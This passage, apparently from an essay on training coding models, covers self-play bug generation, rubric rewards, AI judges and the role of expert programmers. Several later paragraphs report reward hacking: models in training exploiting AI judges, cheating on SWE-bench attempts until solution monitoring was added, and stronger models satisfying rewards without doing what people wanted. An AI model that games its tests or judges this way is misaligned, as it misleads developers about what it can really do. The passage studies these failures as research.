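The bug-writer gets the highest reward for bugs that the solver repairs only occasionally. If the solver repairs a valid bug in some attempts but not all, the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. A success rate of 25% gives a reward of 0.55, and one of 50% gives 0.1. The reward is −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and −1 for an invalid bug. Adjusting the reward for difficulty mattered little, since rewarding validity alone worked almost as well. The instructions mattered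 more, because when Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes that taught the solver little.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play version did better than one trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

Later work has found limits to this. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let a small model invent bugs freely in short programs and train on repairing them. It got better at repairing bugs made by AI models but, after some early progress, worse at repairing bugs made by people. Tests can confirm that a change breaks a program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake, so the invented bugs grew stranger. To correct this, Choi and colleagues added 900 reference bugs, half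 of them written or edited by people. They mixed these into the repair training and rewarded the model for inventing similar ones. The average repair rate was 7 points higher than with ordinary self-play, and 3.4 points higher on the bugs that people had made or edited.

Self-play can also produce many tasks that teach the model nothing. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 invented tasks with four attempts each. All four attempts failed on 47 tasks, and all four passed on 3. When all attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so 79% of the tasks gave the model nothing to learn from. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once, and its solutions could serve as examples.

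Liang and colleagues built their training on this, starting from 101 real issues and using a stronger model as a teacher. Their model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. When they trained the same model without a teacher, using their own version of Wei and colleagues' method, it reached only 29.1%. The teacher scored 38.5%, so some of the gain came from a kind of non-human expert.

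The three studies show that practising on tests can help a model pass tests on unfamiliar tasks, which is a real gain in skill. But because they measured progress with tests, they can't show whether the model also learned to look for the second username check or to avoid writing the same pattern twice.

### Rewards from rubrics and reviewers

Developers can widen the reward to cover more of what reviewers look for, for example by grading each patch against a rubric. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an AI agent explores the project and writes criteria about the requested change, how the program should behave and whether the patch weakens any tests. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a second model grades the patch without running it.

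A rubric can give different scores to attempts with the same test results. Suppose the username rubric gives 3 points for repairing the first check, 3 for repairing the second and 1 for keeping the pattern in one place. The half-finished repair scores 3/7, two separate repairs score 6/7 and the shared pattern scores 7/7, so training favours the shared pattern.

Rubrics can be too strict in the same way as tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the agent write its criteria from the request and the old code, not the reference solution, so that any correct patch should be able to meet them. A rubric can also cover how an agent works. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), criteria can include whether the agent looked in the right files and whether it kept repeating uninformative checks.

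The weak point in training is the method of judging a model's attempts. The Qwen Team compares rewards by whether they are practical to run at training scale, how much of the user's intention they capture and how well they resist exploitation. By its account, tests are practical and fairly hard to exploit but cover "only a thin layer of intent". AI judges capture more, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers capture the intention and are hard to fool, but nobody can hire enough of them to grade every attempt.

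The Qwen Team therefore combined several rewards. For websites, an AI judge clicked through the finished page in a browser, because a judge that only read the code tended to reward longer programs. For repairs, the team kept the tests but also monitored how the model reached its solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, solutions obtained by cheating fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while legitimate ones rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

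### Whether AI still needs expert programmers

Wei and colleagues argue that dependence on human data is a fundamental barrier, because a model trained on people's issues and repairs mostly learns to replay and refine what people have done. People can't produce or check enough examples for it to get much beyond that. If a model can set its own exercises and check its answers with tests, it could improve without waiting for experts, as AlphaZero did.

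Their result is evidence for this, since self-play beat training on human tasks. But their method uses more expert work than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests. The bug-writer may use only test files that already exist in the project, so developers wrote most of the tests that grade the exercises. Developers also wrote the working code that defines a correct repair, and the most successful version of the bug-writer used the project's history as well.

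Go also differs from software because its rules fully determine who has won, and more computing power won't remove this difference. Tests come close to doing the same for contest problems and for faster replacements of existing programs, so AI training in those settings could need almost no further expert help. For most other software, tests cover only some of the requirements, and somebody has to supply the rest.

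The opposing view is that test rewards still require expert work. Experts write fewer sample solutions but spend more time on tests, rubrics and reviews. Cognition's benchmark, for example, took 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. The Qwen Team adds that this work is never finished, because a stronger model finds new ways to satisfy a reward without doing what people wanted.

This view fits current practice better, but it can overstate how much expert time training needs. Choi and colleagues improved self-play with 900 reference bugs, and Liang and colleagues started from 101 issues. AI models now also write rubrics. The Qwen Team built an AI judge to discard training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and needed people mainly to label the examples used to check the judge's reliability. The judge reached at best 76% precision in deciding whether tests matched their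 instructions, so about a quarter of the tasks it approved on that point had tests that didn't match.

Experts may therefore end up checking the judges and marking fairly few attempts themselves. How far this can go depends partly on whether Naur was right that nobody can put an expert's sense of a good change into criteria. If he was, even the best rubric will leave some of it out. A model might still learn the rest from experts' decisions, much as apprentices learn from corrections that nobody fully explains.

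The Qwen Team has tried something similar with ordinary users, training a model on how people reacted to its work. The model's score on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 points. Users are plentiful and know better than any expert what they wanted, but they can correct only what they notice. A customer will complain about receiving somebody else's invoice, but probably won't find out that the pattern for usernames is written in two places.
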